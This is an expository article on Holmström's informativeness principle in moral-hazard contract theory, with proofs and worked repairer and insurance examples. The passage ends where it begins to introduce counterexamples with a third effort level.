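# Holmström's informativeness principle and the payment schemes that induce efficient effort

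## Paying for results when effort is hidden

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how agreements help people with conflicting interests work together. One of its oldest problems is how to pay for work that the payer cannot watch. For example, the owner of a machine may hire a repairer. Careful work takes time and trouble, and the owner cannot tell it from careless work by looking. The owner can see how long the machine runs before it breaks down again, but this is a poor guide to the repairer's care. Some parts wear out whatever anyone does, so a careful repair may fail within a week, while a careless one may hold for years. The owner could pay a flat fee, a set amount for each month the machine runs, or an amount determined by a more complicated rule. In 1979 the Finnish economist Bengt Holmström published two separate theorems that bear on what such rules can achieve.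 He shared the 2016 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Oliver Hart for work on contracts.

The owner is the *principal*, who pays and benefits from the result. The repairer is the *agent*, who acts and bears the cost of acting. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, used both terms broadly, so that an agency relationship exists wherever one party acts for another in some domain of decisions. Employment and government are both examples.

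The agent chooses an *action*, or effort, written $a$. The *outcome* $x$ is the result that both parties observe, here the running time of the machine measured in money. Both may also observe a *signal* $y$, such as an inspection that identifies the part that failed. A *contract*, or payment scheme, is a rule $s$ that fixes the agent's pay for each outcome, $s(x)$, or for each pair of outcome and signal, $s(x,y)$. The rule cannot include the action, usually because the principal does not see it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the technical background to the 2016 prize, adds the case of a principal who sees the action but could not prove it to a court. *Moral hazard* is the incentive problem that arises because pay can depend on results but not on the hidden action.

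### Why a flat fee fails and performance pay costs extra

Moral hazard does harm mainly because most people are *risk-averse*. Economists represent this dislike of risk with a utility function that rises ever more slowly as money increases, such as $U(w) = 2\sqrt{w}$. With this function, a sure payment of 100 gives a utility of 20. A coin toss between 64 and 144 gives 16 or 24, which also averages 20, so the person likes the two equally, even though the toss pays 104 on average. A toss between 0 and 400 also gives an average utility of 20, but it pays 200 on average. An employer who pays this person by coin toss instead of a sure 100 therefore has to add 4 to the average wage in the first case and 100 in the second.

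Someone who cares only about the average outcome is *risk-neutral*. A large firm or an insurer is close to risk-neutral because it has many contracts, and good and bad luck roughly cancel out across them. So if risk were the only consideration, the firm should carry all of it and pay the worker a flat wage.

Suppose that a careful repair holds through the year three times in four, and a careless one only one time in four. Taking care lowers the repairer's utility by 2, and other work would give the repairer a utility of 8. If the owner could see whether the repairer took care, a flat fee of 25, paid only for careful work, would be enough, since $2\sqrt{25} - 2 = 8$. If the owner cannot see it, the same fee gives a careful repairer a utility of 8 and a careless one 10. The fee insures the repairer completely against bad luck and so removes any reason to take care. In a popular account of the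 same prize, also titled *Contract Theory*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) uses this reasoning to explain why car insurance rarely covers the whole damage, because a fully insured driver has less reason to be careful. Zeckhauser (1970), in *Medical Insurance*, had argued of doctors' bills that no practicable market arrangement gives both the best spreading of risk and the right incentives, and that one has to settle for some of each.

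To induce care, the owner must pay the repairer more after a good year than after a bad one. Care raises the chance of a good year by 50 percentage points and lowers the repairer's utility by 2, so the payment after a good year must give the repairer at least 4 more utility than the payment after a bad one. The cheapest payments that do this, and still leave the repairer with an average utility of 8 after subtracting the 2 for care, give a utility of 11 in a good year and 7 in a bad one. These payments are 30.25 and 12.25 in money, and they raise the owner's average bill from 25 to 25.75. The extra 0.75 only compensates the repairer for the risk, so the repairer is no better off and the owner bears the cost.

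Hidden effort can also lead an owner to give up on care. A repairer who is allowed to be careless would accept a flat 16. When effort is visible, care costs the owner 9 more and raises the probability of a good year by 0.5, so it is worth buying whenever the owner values a good year at more than 18. When effort is hidden, the threshold is 19.5. An owner who values a good year at 19 will therefore pay the flat 16 and go without care, even though both parties could gain from care if effort were visible.

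### The principal's problem in symbols

In 1979 Holmström, in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, wrote the general problem as follows. The agent's utility is $U(s(x)) - V(a)$, where $V(a)$ is the cost of the action, and the principal's is $G(x - s(x))$, which is simply $x - s(x)$ if the principal is risk-neutral. Write $E[\,\cdot \mid a]$ for an average over the luck of the draw when the agent takes action $a$. The principal looks for a contract $s$, together with the action $a$ that the contract will bring about:

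$$\max_{s,\,a}\; E[G(x - s(x)) \mid a]$$

subject to

$$E[U(s(x)) \mid a] - V(a) \;\ge\; \bar{u},$$

$$E[U(s(x)) \mid a] - V(a) \;\ge\; E[U(s(x)) \mid a'] - V(a') \quad \text{for every other action } a'.$$

The line with $\bar{u}$ is the *participation constraint*, which requires that the agent do at least as well by taking the job as by staying out. In the example, $\bar{u}$ was 8. The last line is the *incentive constraint*, which requires that the agent do at least as well with the intended action as with any other.

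The principal can be said to "choose" an action that only the agent controls. The two parties know each other's preferences and agree on the probabilities when they sign, so, as Hart and Holmström (1986) stress in *The Theory of Contracts*, the principal can work out what the agent will do without seeing it. Situations in which the agent already knows something relevant before signing belong to a different theory, adverse selection.

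The *first best* is the best arrangement if the principal could observe the agent's action, which would remove the incentive constraint. The principal could then use what Holmström called a forcing contract, which pays a flat wage for the right action and imposes a penalty for any other. The *second best* is the best arrangement when the principal cannot observe the action, so the constraint remains.

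Sometimes the two coincide even though effort is hidden. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) lists three such cases. If luck plays no part, the outcome reveals the action, so it is enough to pay the wage only for the right outcome.

If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can in effect rent out the machine. Harris and Raviv (1979) prove in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that no contract does better. Take any contract, even one that depends on the action itself, and let $c$ be what the principal gets from it on average. Replace it with $s(x) = x - c$, so that the agent hands over $c$ and keeps the rest. The principal now gets $c$ for certain, which is at least as good as getting it on average. The agent can act as before for the same average pay, and will act differently only if that is better for them. Neither party loses, and the new contract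 depends only on the outcome. However, the agent has to be able to pay $c$ even after a bad outcome, and few repairers have that much money.

In the remaining case, let $x = a + \varepsilon$, where the luck $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let $a^*$ be the action the principal wants. An agent who takes $a^*$ never produces less than $a^*$, so a lower outcome proves slacking. The principal can threaten a severe penalty for such an outcome, and a diligent agent bears no risk because he will never have to pay it. This works only because some outcomes are impossible under the right action. In most jobs, a bad result suggests that the agent slacked but doesn't prove it.

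### Choosing a distribution

Early writers on the problem described luck explicitly, as a state of nature $\theta$ that combines with effort to produce the outcome, $x = x(a,\theta)$. That is the natural way to think about a repair, but the mathematics turns out badly. If an agent has chosen the best effort, a small change of effort must not pay, and in this notation the condition reads

$$E[\,U'(s(x))\, s'(x)\, x_a(a,\theta)\,] = V'(a),$$

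where $x_a$ is the extra outcome from a little more effort. The contract $s$ is the unknown, and the condition contains its slope $s'$. A contract need not have a slope everywhere: the one with the severe penalty below $a^*$ has a cliff in it. Holmström, crediting Frøystein Gjesdal, pointed out that Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, and Harris and Raviv in a 1976 draft had given incorrect solutions to examples of roughly this kind.

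James Mirrlees, a British economist, got rid of $\theta$. For any given effort, the luck that the agent does not control produces some probability distribution over outcomes, with a density $f(x \mid a)$. So one may as well regard the agent as choosing a distribution from a menu, at a price $V(a)$. The same condition then becomes

$$\int U(s(x))\, f_a(x \mid a)\, dx = V'(a),$$

where $f_a(x \mid a)$ is the rate at which the density at $x$ changes as effort rises. The slope of the contract has gone. The pay for each outcome enters on its own, multiplied by a number that the contract cannot alter, and the principal can therefore find the best payment one outcome at a time. The little example with the good and bad years was already in this form: it needed the probabilities three quarters and one quarter, and no account at all of how machines wear out.

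The *first-order approach* replaces the whole set of incentive constraints with this one condition. It can give the wrong answer, because an agent who would not gain from a small change of effort may still gain from a large one. Mirrlees proved this in a 1975 paper, *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, first published as Mirrlees (1999). Hart and Holmström took the idea of the menu further by dropping effort from the notation and letting the agent choose the distribution over outcomes directly. Their version also covers an agent who learns something about the job after signing and before acting, since any plan for using that knowledge amounts to a distribution over outcomes.

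Holmström's own illustration was a repairer with a continuous choice of effort. The running time $x$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $a$, the cost of effort is $a^2$, the utility of money is $2\sqrt{w}$ as before, and the owner is risk-neutral. For one particular weighting of the two parties' interests, in which the agent's utility counts half, the second-best contract is

$$s(x) = \left(\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2.$$

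The square root of the pay is $x/2 + 1/4$, so the repairer's average utility is $a + 1/2$ from pay and $a + 1/2 - a^2$ after the cost of effort. The repairer therefore chooses $a = 1/2$, which gives the maximum of 3/4. The contract pays 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once and 1/4 if it runs for the average time. Pay then rises more and more steeply, and for running times above about 2.9 the owner pays out more than the machine has earned.

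With visible effort and the same weighting, the repairer would work twice as hard, $a = 1$, for a flat payment of 1/4. Holmström's weighted measure of welfare would then be 3/4, against 9/16 with hidden effort. These figures are a little awkward to interpret because the repairer's own utility also differs: it is zero in the first best and 3/4 when effort is hidden. Holding it at 3/4 in both cases gives a first-best effort of about 0.76 and leaves the owner with about 0.32 on average, against 0.19 when effort is hidden. Slightly less than half of that difference is extra pay for bearing risk, and the rest comes from the lower effort.

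### The work before 1979 and three questions

Robert Wilson (1969) and Ross (1973) asked when sharing the proceeds would make the agent evaluate gambles as the principal does. Harris and Raviv observe that effort itself caused the agent no disutility in those models, and the two parties could disagree only because their attitudes to risk differed. Spence and Zeckhauser brought a hidden action into the theory of insurance. Mirrlees treated worker motivation in general in his 1975 paper, and again in *The Optimal Structure of Incentives and Authority Within an Organization* (1976), this time with a focus on pay schedules inside a firm. Harris and Raviv then asked when it helps to monitor the agent imperfectly. They assumed that monitoring could detect any shirking, however slight, with some probability. Holmström objected that with large enough penalties this is nearly as good as observing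 the agent directly.

This work left three questions that are easy to confuse: which information should affect pay, which actions payments can bring about, and which payments lead to the *efficient action*, the one that maximizes the total expected value to all principals minus the agent's cost. Holmström answered the first in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), proving that a further signal can improve the contract exactly when it provides information about the action that the outcome does not. His *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, published the same year, bears on the third. It examines which payments lead people to report truthfully what each result is worth to them, so that a group can take the efficient decision, when the possible valuations form a convex set (one that contains every weighted average of its members).

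A proof establishes what follows from the model's assumptions, and a counterexample can expose an unstated one, but neither can establish that actual repairers or managers resemble the agent in the model. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the cost of effort and the probabilities and sees the action that the principal cannot, and can therefore compare what people do with what the theory predicts. However, the stakes are usually small, and "effort" is often just a number that the subject picks. Records of real contracts cover actual work and pay, but they are hard to interpret because firms choose their contracts and workers choose their firms. If people on performance pay produce more, the pay may have made them work harder, or more productive people may have sought out those jobs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore puts most trust in cases where something outside the parties'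 control fixed the contract. Its best-known example is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned insurance plans at random and found moral hazard where some specialists had expected none.

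## Proof that every informative signal improves the contract

Holmström's theorem about signals follows from a formula for the best possible pay. Most of the work goes into the formula.

### The rule for optimal pay

The principal can choose the pay for each outcome separately. Suppose the principal raises $s(x)$ slightly at one outcome $x$ and leaves the rest of the contract alone. The principal loses $G'(x-s(x))\,f(x\mid a)$, the value of the money times the probability of paying it. The agent gains $U'(s(x))\,f(x\mid a)$ in average utility, which makes the job more attractive and lets the principal save on pay elsewhere. The agent's gain from working slightly harder also changes by $U'(s(x))\,f_a(x\mid a)$, which is positive if effort makes $x$ more likely and negative if effort makes it less likely.

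Let $\lambda$ be what a unit of the agent's utility is worth to the principal, and $\mu$ what a unit of extra incentive is worth. (In the language of optimization, these are the Lagrange multipliers of the participation and incentive constraints.) At the best payment the loss equals the gains:

$$G'(x-s(x))\,f(x\mid a) = \lambda\,U'(s(x))\,f(x\mid a) + \mu\,U'(s(x))\,f_a(x\mid a).$$

Dividing by $U'f$ gives the rule:

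$$\frac{G'(x-s(x))}{U'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x\mid a)}{f(x\mid a)}.$$

Holmström credits the first version of this formula to a 1974 paper by Mirrlees. Holmström added upper and lower limits on the agent's pay, because without them a best contract may not exist. If the formula gives a payment outside these limits, the contract pays the nearest limit.

The left side is the rate at which the principal loses utility as the agent gains it. It rises with the agent's pay, so a larger right side means a larger payment. If the principal is risk-neutral, the left side is $1/U'(s)$, the money needed to give the agent one more unit of utility. With the utility function $2\sqrt{w}$, this equals $\sqrt{w}$.

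If $\mu$ were zero, the left side would be the same at every outcome. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, calls this the Borch rule, which describes the best way to share risk when incentives do not matter. With a risk-neutral principal, the rule implies a flat wage.

The ratio $f_a/f$ is the proportional rate at which an outcome becomes more likely as effort rises. Holmström read it as a ratio of benefit to cost. Moving pay away from the Borch rule at $x$ affects incentives in proportion to $f_a$ and reduces the benefit of sharing risk in proportion to $f$. Since probabilities add to one, the ratio averages zero over all outcomes, so the bonuses and penalties (measured on the left side of the formula) cancel on average.

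### Why the incentive term is positive

We must prove that $\mu$ is positive, because the first-order approach turns the incentive constraint into an equation, and the multiplier of an equation can have either sign. If $\mu$ were negative, the agent would earn less after the outcomes that effort makes more likely. Mirrlees showed in 1976 that $\mu$ is positive if $f_a/f$ increases with $x$. Holmström needed only that effort shifts outcomes upward, meaning that the chance of an outcome above $z$ never falls with effort for any $z$, and rises for some $z$.

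His proof uses the condition for the best action:

$$\int G(x-s(x))\,f_a(x\mid a)\,dx \;+\; \mu\left[\int U(s(x))\,f_{aa}(x\mid a)\,dx - V''(a)\right] = 0.$$

The first term is the principal's gain when the agent works slightly harder under the same contract. The bracketed term is the rate at which the agent's marginal net benefit from effort changes as effort rises. It cannot be positive, since the agent has chosen the effort that maximizes net benefit.

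Suppose that $\mu$ is zero or negative, and compare the contract with the pure risk-sharing contract for the same $\lambda$. Where effort makes an outcome more likely, the agent receives no more than under risk sharing, so the principal keeps no less. Where effort makes an outcome less likely, the principal keeps no more. The principal therefore gains at least as much from extra effort as under pure risk sharing, where the gain is strictly positive because the principal's share grows with the outcome. So the first term of the equation is positive, and the second is at least zero because it is a product of two numbers that are zero or negative. The sum cannot be zero, so $\mu$ must be positive.

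The principal would therefore always like the agent to work a little harder under the second-best contract. The agent also always bears some risk that the principal is better able to carry, so the second best is strictly worse than the first best.

### Two levels of effort and the statistical test

The formula is easier to interpret when the agent has only two options, high effort $H$ and low effort $L$, and the principal is risk-neutral. In *Lecture Slides* (Holmström, 2016), from his course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he derives this version in the same way, by choosing the best payment one outcome at a time:

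$$\frac{1}{U'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1-\frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is positive. It cannot be negative because the constraint is an inequality, and if it were zero, pay would be flat and the agent would choose low effort.

The repairer's careful work holds through the year three times in four, and careless work holds one time in four. A good year is therefore a third as likely after careless work as after careful work, and a bad year is three times as likely. The formula becomes $\sqrt{w} = \lambda + \tfrac{2}{3}\mu$ for a good year and $\sqrt{w} = \lambda - 2\mu$ for a bad one. The payments of 30.25 and 12.25 fit it with $\lambda = 5$ and $\mu = 0.75$. Compared with the flat fee of 25, whose square root is 5, the square root of pay is 0.5 higher after a good year and 1.5 lower after a bad one. The penalty is three times the bonus because a bad year is much stronger evidence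 of carelessness than a good year is of care.

Economists and statisticians call $f_H(x)/f_L(x)$ the *likelihood ratio*. The agent receives a bonus when it is above 1 and a penalty when it is below 1, and both grow as the ratio moves further from 1. The principal therefore sets pay as if inferring the agent's effort from the outcome. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström called this "quite surprising", because the principal designed the contract to induce high effort and already knows that it succeeded.

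This is because the principal sets the penalties before the agent acts. A penalty at outcome $x$ would hurt a careless agent in proportion to $f_L(x)$ and a careful one in proportion to $f_H(x)$. The principal has to compensate only the careful agent for the risk, because the contract induces the agent to be careful. The cheapest way to deter carelessness is therefore to put the heaviest penalties on outcomes where $f_L/f_H$ is large. A statistician testing whether the agent had been careful would use the same ratio.

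For this to work, the principal has to stick to the contract. Stole points out that once the agent has acted, but before anyone knows the outcome, both parties could gain by replacing the contract with a flat payment. The careful repairer would accept a sure 25, which would save the owner 0.75 on average. But a repairer who expected this offer would not have taken care.

The best contract bases pay on what the outcome indicates about effort, so it can pay less for higher output. Stole gives an example with three outcomes, from worst to best. High effort produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and low effort with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The middle outcome is four times as likely after low effort as after high effort, while the worst is only 1.25 times as likely. If we keep the repairer's utility function, cost of effort and outside option, the best contract pays about 23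 for the worst outcome, 7 for the middle one and 32 for the best. Pay is sure to rise with output only if the likelihood ratio does too. This contract would fail if the repairer could damage the machine unnoticed, because turning a middle outcome into the worst one would raise the repairer's pay.

### The theorem

Now suppose that both parties also observe a signal $y$. The derivation goes through as before, with the joint density $f(x,y\mid a)$ in place of $f(x\mid a)$:

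$$\frac{G'(x-s(x,y))}{U'(s(x,y))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x,y\mid a)}{f(x,y\mid a)}.$$

If the ratio on the right varies with $y$ at a given $x$, the best contract must also vary with $y$. If the ratio depends only on $x$, a contract based on $x$ alone satisfies the formula.

Holmström called a signal *valuable* if some contract $s(x,y)$ makes both parties strictly better off than the best contract $s(x)$. His theorem concerns an optimal contract $s(x)$ under which the agent has a single best action, which is neither the lowest nor the highest possible. A signal is then valuable if and only if there are no functions $g$ and $h$ such that

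$$f(x,y\mid a) = g(x,y)\,h(x,a)$$

for every action $a$ and almost every pair $(x,y)$.

When such functions exist, the action affects how likely each outcome is but not how the signal varies once the outcome is known. Then $x$ is a *sufficient statistic* for the pair $(x,y)$, meaning that it contains all the pair's information about the action. A coin toss adds nothing to $x$, and neither does a second clock that shows the running time with a random error. When no such functions exist, the signal is *informative*.

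A signal can be informative even if the agent has no influence on it. Suppose that power surges destroy one machine in five during the year, however well the repairer worked, and that the probabilities in the repair example already include these losses. Careful work then leads to a good year with probability 3/4, a bad year with a surge with probability 1/5, and a bad year without a surge with probability 1/20. For careless work, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/5 and 11/20. A surge is equally likely either way, so on its own it is no evidence of whether the repairer took care. But a bad year without a surge is eleven times as likely after careless work as after careful work, while a bad year with a surge is no evidence of either.

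When surges are recorded, the cheapest contract that induces care pays about 26.27 after a good year, 9.77 after a bad year without a surge, and exactly 25 after a surge, the same as the flat fee when effort is visible. The owner's average payment falls from 25.75 to about 25.19. Paying for care is now worthwhile for any owner who values a good year at more than about 18.4, down from 19.5.

Holmström concludes that pay should sometimes depend on things the agent can't control, contrary to the "controllability principle" in accounting. Any ordinary measure of performance already includes some luck, so information about that luck, such as the results of similar firms, can make the measure more accurate.

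### Why an uninformative signal has no value

For this half of the proof, take any contract $s(x,y)$ and suppose that $y$ is uninformative. At each outcome $x$, replace the varying payments with a single payment $\bar{s}(x)$ that gives the agent the same average utility:

$$U(\bar{s}(x)) = \frac{\int U(s(x,y))\,g(x,y)\,dy}{\int g(x,y)\,dy}.$$

The weights in this average do not depend on the action, so each action gives the agent the same utility as before, and the agent chooses the same action.

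The principal is at least as well off. Because the agent is risk-averse, Jensen's inequality implies that a sure payment giving the same average utility costs no more than the average of the varying payments. If the principal is risk-averse too, applying the inequality again shows that the steadier payments also help the principal directly. So for every contract that uses $y$, there is one that ignores $y$ and is at least as good for both parties.

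If the signal were informative, the weights would depend on the action, and the argument would fail. In the contract that pays 25 after a surge and 9.77 after an unexplained breakdown, the owner could replace the two payments with a single payment for a bad year that gave a careful repairer the same average utility. But surges cause most of a careful repairer's bad years and only a minority of a careless repairer's, so the change would make a careless repairer better off, and the repairer would no longer choose to take care.

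### Why an informative signal has value

For the other half of the proof, start from the best contract that ignores $y$ and fix an outcome $x$ at which $y$ is informative. The possible signals then fall into a set $Y$ and its complement $Y^c$, such that

$$\frac{f_a(x,Y\mid a)}{f(x,Y\mid a)} > \frac{f_a(x,Y^c\mid a)}{f(x,Y^c\mid a)}.$$

Signals in $Y$ are therefore better evidence of effort. Suppose the principal raises pay by a small amount $\delta$ when the signal falls in $Y$, and lowers it by $\delta\,f(x,Y\mid a)/f(x,Y^c\mid a)$ when it does not, so that average pay at $x$ stays the same.

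The old contract paid the same amount at $x$ whatever the signal, so the agent values a little extra money equally in both cases. The gain and the loss therefore cancel, except for a term of order $\delta^2$ that represents the added risk. The same is true for the principal. The agent's incentive to work harder, however, rises by

$$\delta\,U'(s(x))\,f(x,Y\mid a)\left[\frac{f_a(x,Y\mid a)}{f(x,Y\mid a)}-\frac{f_a(x,Y^c\mid a)}{f(x,Y^c\mid a)}\right],$$

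which is positive and proportional to $\delta$ itself. Each unit of incentive is worth $\mu$ to the principal, and $\mu$ is positive. When $\delta$ is small enough, this gain outweighs the cost of the risk. Making the same change over a range of outcomes with positive probability leaves the principal strictly better off, and the principal can pass part of the gain to the agent so that both benefit.

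In the surge example, the contract without the signal gives the repairer a utility of 11 in a good year and 7 in a bad one. The owner can use the signal to raise the bad-year utility to 7.1 after a surge and lower it to 6.6 after an unexplained breakdown. A careful repairer suffers four surges for every unexplained breakdown, so their average utility does not change, while a careless repairer's falls by 0.2. The added risk costs the owner only 0.0025. Because carelessness is now less attractive, the owner can reduce the difference in utility between good and bad years from 4 to 3.6, for a net saving of about 0.14.

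An informative signal improves the contract even when it is very noisy, because the principal can make pay depend on it only slightly. Holmström notes that Harris and Raviv's work could suggest, wrongly, that a very noisy signal would add more risk than it is worth. A supervisor's report is informative if it depends at all on the agent's action and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Hence, Holmström wrote, "even the most casual supervision" can benefit both parties.

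### Credit and assumptions

Steven Shavell reached part of the result independently. His paper *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979) compared the best fees when the principal knows only the outcome with the best fees when the principal also has information, possibly imperfect, about what the agent did. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he proved that an informative signal is valuable, but not that an uninformative one is worthless. Holmström acknowledges Shavell's proof and traces the idea of a small change in pay to a 1976 paper by Gjesdal, which covered signals independent of the outcome.

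Both proofs assume that utility is *separable*, meaning that the agent's total utility is the utility from money minus the cost of effort, so effort does not change the agent's attitude to risk. Holmström remarks that the argument for informative signals can do without this assumption. Without it, however, uninformative signals can also have value. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, cites an example by Gjesdal in which the agent's dislike of risk depends on the action and random pay makes both parties better off.

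The proof assumes that the agent has a single best action, with room to move in either direction, which ensures that a small change in pay leads to a small change in effort. An agent with two equally good actions might jump from one to the other. Holmström also excluded unusual distributions for which the ratio $f_a/f$ is independent of $y$ at one action but not at others.

Finally, the result that $\mu$ is positive comes from the first-order approach. Holmström's use of the approach depends on the agent's choice being unique, which he wrote was very hard to verify outside specific problems, and he left the question open. The approach can fail, though *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) finds it valid in several applied examples where the agent's outside option is not too poor.

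Holmström relaxed the assumption that the agent knows no more than the principal when choosing the action. For example, a repairer may open the machine and see how worn it is before deciding how hard to work. An uninformative signal is still worthless in this case, and an informative one is still valuable unless its effects in the different situations the agent might face happen to cancel out exactly.

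### The repairer with a continuous choice of effort

In Holmström's own example, the exponential running time with mean $a$ has the density $f(x\mid a) = \tfrac{1}{a}e^{-x/a}$, so $f_a/f = (x-a)/a^2$ and the formula gives

$$\sqrt{s(x)} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{x-a}{a^2}.$$

A repairer who chooses effort $a'$ has an average utility of $2\lambda + 2\mu(a'-a)/a^2 - a'^2$. This is highest at $a' = \mu/a^2$, so the repairer chooses the intended effort $a$ if $\mu = a^3$. The first-order approach is valid here because this utility has a single peak.

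Average pay is then $\lambda^2 + a^4$. The first term is the flat payment, and the second is the cost of making the repairer bear risk. If the repairer's utility has weight $\lambda$, the total welfare of the two parties is

$$a - \lambda^2 - a^4 + \lambda(2\lambda - a^2),$$

and the best effort satisfies $4a^3 + 2\lambda a = 1$. For $\lambda = 1/2$ this gives $a = 1/2$ and the contract $(x/2+1/4)^2$, as before. With visible effort the term $a^4$ drops out, which is why the best effort is then 1.

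Holmström then added a component that the repairer cannot influence, with an exponential life of mean $k$. The machine stops as soon as either part fails. Without knowing which part failed, the owner should pay

$$s(x) = \left[\lambda + \frac{\mu_1}{a^2}\left(x-\frac{ak}{a+k}\right)\right]^2, \qquad \mu_1 = a^3\left(1+\frac{a}{k}\right)^2.$$

Now let $y = 0$ if the repairer's part failed and $y = 1$ if the other one did. The best contract becomes

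$$s(x,0) = \left[\lambda + \mu_2\left(\frac{x}{a^2}-\frac{1}{a}\right)\right]^2, \qquad s(x,1) = \left[\lambda + \mu_2\,\frac{x}{a^2}\right]^2, \qquad \mu_2 = a^3\left(1+\frac{a}{k}\right).$$

Since $\mu_1$ is larger than $\mu_2$, the same effort costs more to induce when the owner cannot tell which part failed.

For $a = k = \lambda = 1/2$, the contract without the signal pays $4x^2$. With the signal, the owner pays $x^2$ if the repairer's part failed and $(x+\tfrac12)^2$ if the other one did. Either way, a repairer who chooses effort $a'$ gets an average utility of

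$$\frac{2a'}{a'+\tfrac12} - a'^2,$$

which is highest at $a' = 1/2$, where it is 3/4. The repairer therefore works equally hard and is equally well off. The machine runs for 1/4 on average, and each part is equally likely to fail first. The average of $4x^2$ is 1/2, while the two payments in the contract with the signal average 1/8 and 5/8, for a total average of 3/8. A flat payment with the same utility would cost 1/4, so the signal halves the cost of risk from 1/4 to 1/8.

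When the other part fails, the repairer earns at least the flat payment of 1/4. Pay still rises with the running time, because a longer run is evidence that the repairer's own part was holding up. But if the machine runs for longer than 1/2, a repairer who was not at fault earns less with the signal, $(x+\tfrac12)^2$, than without it, $4x^2$, because the owner no longer has to offer very large rewards for long runs.

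These figures compare the cost of one fixed level of effort, a level higher than the owner would want. The machine earns only 1/4 on average, less than the repairer's pay under either contract. With $\lambda$ still at 1/2, the best effort is about 0.26 without the signal and 0.28 with it, and the weighted measure of welfare rises only from about 0.377 to 0.381.

### Why insurance policies have deductibles

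A *deductible* is a fixed amount of any loss that the insured person has to pay. In the insurance version of the problem, the insurer is the principal, the insured person is the agent, and the action $a$ is the level of precautions. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of an accident, which falls as precautions increase, and suppose precautions do not affect the size of the damage once an accident happens. Locking the door, for instance, makes a burglary less likely but has little effect on what a burglar takes.

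The size of the damage is then an uninformative signal. If there is no accident, $f_a/f$ equals $-p'(a)/(1-p(a))$, which is positive. If there is one, the ratio equals $p'(a)/p(a)$, which is negative and the same for every amount of damage. With a risk-neutral insurer, the pay rule therefore gives the insured person one level of wealth without an accident and one lower level after any accident. The insurer pays for all the damage except a fixed deductible. For a homeowner with the wealth levels from the repair example, 30.25 without a burglary and 12.25 after one, the deductible would be 18 however much the burglar took.

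Holmström adds that this policy is enforceable only if the insurer learns of every accident. A homeowner who can hide a burglary will not report a loss smaller than the deductible. In that case, the best policy is slightly different, and the homeowner bears the small losses.

If precautions also affect the amount of damage, that amount is informative about whether the insured person took them. A sprinkler, for example, does little to prevent fires but makes large ones less likely. The best policy then makes the insured person's share depend on the size of the loss. As long as precautions make every size of loss less likely, the policy still includes a deductible. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys the theory of when to use a deductible and when to use co-insurance, in which the insured person pays a share of the loss.

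The economist Kenneth Arrow had already shown that policies with a pure deductible can be optimal without moral hazard, when insurers charge more than the average cost of claims. Both theories predict deductibles, so the existence of deductibles is weak evidence for Holmström's explanation in particular.

### How much a signal is worth

Holmström pointed out that his theorem does not show how valuable a signal is, which matters when information costs money. Suppose an inspector reports whether the repairer took care and is right 51 times in 100, independently of how long the machine runs. The report is informative, so by the theorem it has value. But in the example with good and bad years, it lowers the owner's average bill by only about 0.002, compared with about 0.56 for the record of surges. Seeing the effort itself would save 0.75, the most any signal can save for the same level of care.

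Holmström suggested that, roughly, the more a signal makes $f_a/f$ vary, the more it is worth. In this example the relation is exact, because the cost of risk is 1 divided by the variance of $f_L/f_H$ under careful work. The variance is 4/3 without a signal, which gives a cost of 0.75, and 16/3 with the record of surges, which gives a cost of 0.1875.

The theorem also does not rank two signals when neither contains the other, such as an inspector's report and a customer survey. Holmström believed that in general one could rank such signals only by a criterion of the statistician David Blackwell, under which one signal is better than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. This criterion leaves many pairs unranked. Xia recounts that Kim (1995) ranked more of them by comparing the spread of their likelihood ratios. Xia derives the exact condition under which one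 signal is at least as cheap as another for every separable problem, whatever the agent's costs and whichever action the principal wants. This condition is weaker than Blackwell's in general, but the two coincide when neither signal has redundant readings.

When information is expensive, the principal can collect it selectively. Holmström gives the examples of investigating only after a bad outcome and investigating at random. Both still provide an informative signal and cost less than investigating every time. Random checks work especially well if the investigation is precise. If it reveals the action exactly and the principal can impose heavy penalties, even a very small probability of a check is enough.

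Holmström also warned that an informative signal may be useless if the parties, for administrative reasons, consider only simple contracts. Suppose that a careful repairer adjusts a valve, up as often as down, while a careless one leaves it alone, and that the direction is unrelated to how long the machine runs. The valve's position is informative. But a contract that adds a fixed amount for each turn upward and deducts the same amount for each turn downward gives careful and careless repairers the same average pay, while exposing the careful one to extra risk. An owner limited to such linear contracts does best to ignore the valve. A bonus for moving it in either direction would improve the contract, and depends only on whether the valve moved. Holmström showed that, if $f_a/f$ is continuous, some yes-or-no summary of an informative signal is always valuable, and he suggested this as a reason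 why contracts with only two cases are so common.

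## Counterexamples and the repaired theorem

Holmström's proof that informative signals are valuable relies on the first-order approach, which considers only small changes in effort. When a large change tempts the agent more than a small one, some informative signals are worthless, so the theorem needs a stronger definition of "informative".

### When the tempting deviation is a large one

The repairer now has a third option, which is to hurry. Hurrying lowers the repairer's utility by 1.5 and leads to a good year half the time. As before, careful work lowers utility by 2 and leads to a good year three times in four, while careless work doesn't lower utility and leads to a good year one time in four. Effort has increasing returns here because giving up the first 1.5 units of utility raises the chance of a good year by 25 percentage points, and giving up another half unit raises it by 25 more.

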